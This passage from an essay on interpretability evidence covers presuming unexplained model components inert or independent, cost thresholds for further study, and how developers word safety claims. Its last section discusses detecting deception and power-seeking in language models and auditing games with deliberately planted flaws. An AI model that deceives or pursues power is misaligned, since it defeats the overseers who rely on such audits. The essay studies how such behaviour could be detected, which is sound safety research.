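| Deleting a component | the model works well enough without it | losing an ability, perhaps on rare inputs | keep it until tests cover the intended use |
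| Vouching for safety | they can't combine to cause the harm in question | harm to other people | treat them as a possible source of harm |

The same neuron could be labeled "inert" in one report and "functional" in another, even with the same evidence, because the reports are used to decide on different actions. Similarly, a doctor may think an infection unlikely and still prescribe an antibiotic if the infection would be deadly.

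People may also reuse a label for a different purpose. For example, a researcher explaining one behaviour may set aside 5,000 neurons and publish a list of them as "inactive". An engineer who wants a smaller model could then use that list to decide what to delete. To prevent this, the researcher has to publish the inputs, the measure and the kind of ablation along with the label.

It is also hard to decide who should estimate how much harm a mistake would do and how much work it would take to prevent. A developer in a hurry has a reason to understate the harm from a miss, and a critic can describe a disaster so large that no amount of testing would be enough. The pilot can fasten a seat belt with almost no effort, but studying every component of a model could take longer than the model stays in use. The rule therefore works only if people agree on these estimates and the standard of proof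 before they see the results. It is still the best of the four for making decisions, because it separates what a component does from what to do about it.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have a different way of handling what they can't explain. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from estimates about prime numbers. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. How often are x and x + 2 both prime? Nobody can prove the answer, but if the two events are unrelated, the probability is about

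1/ln N × 1/ln N

The presumption of independence is the rule of multiplying the probabilities of two events until someone finds a connection between them. The primality of x and the primality of x + 2 are connected, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. The known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same rule gives a badly wrong answer until someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even.

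For two quantities X and Y, the rule assumes that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. This is the same as assuming that their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is zero. In one of Christiano and colleagues' methods for estimating the output of a circuit, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariances are worth calculating, and the method sets every other covariance to zero.

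People might take this for a mathematical version of presuming inertness, but it makes a different assumption. It leaves each component's own variation in place and assumes only that the components don't vary together. Suppose the explained part of a model favours the right answer by 30 logits. Another 100 unexplained components each push for or against it, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of their sum is

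100 + 100 × 99 × r

The table treats the sum as normally distributed.

| Assumption about the 100 components | Standard deviation of their sum | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All inert | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 10 | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between each pair | 33 | 18% |
| Moving exactly together | 100 | 38% |

Presuming that the unknown parts are inert sets the estimated risk to zero. Presuming independence instead gives a small risk and shows that the estimate depends on correlation, since even a weak correlation makes errors common. Gross and colleagues suggested an assumption of this kind to replace the worst case in their compact proofs.

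Zero is also a more natural guess for a correlation than for the size of an effect. A correlation can be positive or negative, and without more information there is no reason to expect one sign over the other. The size of an effect can't be negative, so a guess of zero can only be too low.

The presumption of independence can still fail badly for components of a trained network, which often share an input. In the small network with the backup neurons, A and B are each active half the time. If they were independent, both would be silent a quarter of the time, but both copy u, so they are silent together half the time. For counterweights, the presumption overestimates the combined effect instead. If one component contributes x and another contributes −0.7x, where x has variance 1, independence gives their sum a variance of 1.49, while the true variance is 0.09.

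Filling the gaps with zeros can even contradict what people already know. Christiano and colleagues take three quantities, X, Y and Z, with averages of zero and variances of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we set it to zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

Since a square can't be negative and X and Z both follow Y closely, the covariance of X and Z has to be at least 0.62. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess here, but they don't know an efficient way to make equally good guesses in general. They list six properties that a reasonable method should have and know of no method with all six.

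The method's estimate also depends on who supplies the arguments. If a quantity is the sum of many unknown terms, someone who reveals only the positive ones can push the estimate far too high, even though every revealed term is correct. Letting an opponent reveal terms in reply doesn't always solve this. An auditor has the same problem if the developer chooses which components to report on, so the auditor should ask how the developer chose them.

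*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. By this test, a researcher who can already tell that ablation will understate the importance of components with backups should correct the estimate before anyone uses it.

Christiano and colleagues hope such estimates will eventually help people judge the risk of rare failures in AI systems without the full understanding that interpretability researchers seek or the certainty of a proof. For now, people can use the presumption of independence to reason about unexplained components together, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

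### A worked case

The choice between these rules depends partly on how many components matter, a number people seldom estimate. Suppose a model has 10,000 unexplained components and 200 of them matter for the purpose at hand. As before, a test detects 60% of those that matter and clears 95% of those that don't.

| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds an effect | 120 | 490 | 610 |
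| Test clears the component | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |

A cleared component still has a 0.85% chance (80/9,390) of mattering, a little less than half the 2% chance it had before the test. The chance is low mostly because few components mattered to begin with. For the same reason, four out of five components on which the test finds an effect don't matter.

Is it worth studying the cleared components more closely? Let c be the cost of a study that always gives the right answer, and M the cost of missing one component that matters. Studying all of them costs 9,390c and prevents losses of 80M, so it pays if

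M > (9,390/80)c, or about 120c

If further study costs $1,000 per component, it is worth doing when a miss would cost more than about $120,000. An engineer who risks only a slightly worse chatbot might stop here, but someone checking for a behaviour that could cause a serious accident should continue.

The threshold changes with the share of components that matter at the start, even if the test stays the same.

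| Share that matter | Cleared components that still matter | Further study pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | about 1,200 studies |
| 2% | 0.85% | about 120 studies |
| 20% | 9.5% | about 11 studies |

Nobody knows this share for a large language model, so people who presume a component is inert and people who presume it has a function may be assuming different rows of the table. A random sample of cleared components would help settle it. But even if none of 300 sampled components mattered, the 3/n rule given earlier would still leave an upper limit of about 1%.

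Repeating a quick test may help less than expected, because the second test can miss the same components as the first. If each test misses 40% of the 200 components that matter, and the misses are independent, both tests will miss only about 32. But if the first test missed its 80 because each has a backup, another single-component ablation would miss all 80 again. The second test should therefore have different weaknesses. For example, it could remove groups of components or use other kinds of input.

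The numbers also show why deleting one component and making a claim about a whole model need different evidence. Someone who deletes one cleared component at random has a better than 99% chance of picking one that doesn't matter. But the claim that no cleared component matters is true only if the test caught all 200 components that do. If misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.6²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Even with a 99% detection rate, the test would catch all 200 only 13% of the time.

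### How developers word the evidence

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that because people don't understand how models work inside, they can't predict harmful behaviours well and "struggle to rule them out". At the time, he thought nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real situations, but he didn't conclude that models lacked these tendencies. He attributed the missing evidence to the lack of any way to catch a model in the act. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments for the risk convincing and with those who didn't.

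His figures support this caution. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, researchers had found at most 3%. Suppose they search the known features for one that represents deceiving the user and find none. If such a feature exists and is as likely to be on the list as any other, the search would still fail 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, so the failed search is almost no evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

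Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems. He says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a tool would be valuable for finding things to fix. But the test in the worked case also detects most of the components that matter, and it still misses 80. Amodei says more might be possible if people could see inside models properly, such as blocking every way of tricking a model into giving dangerous information.

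He also describes an experiment that begins to measure how well auditors detect problems. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Some succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can help people find a flaw they know is there. To learn how reliable a clean result is, Anthropic would also have to give the teams models without a planted flaw, not tell them which were which, and count how often they cleared a flawed one.

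The essay argues for more research, whereas developers make claims about the safety of particular models. They make these claims in system cards, which report on the testing of new models, and may also make them in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In either document, "we found a feature for deception, and suppressing it reduced deception" reports evidence that something is present. "We looked for such a feature and found none" reports a failed search, which is useful only if the developer also explains how likely the search was to succeed. "The model has no tendency to deceive" is a claim of absence, and a developer that bases it on a failed search also has to show that the unexplained components could not produce deception.
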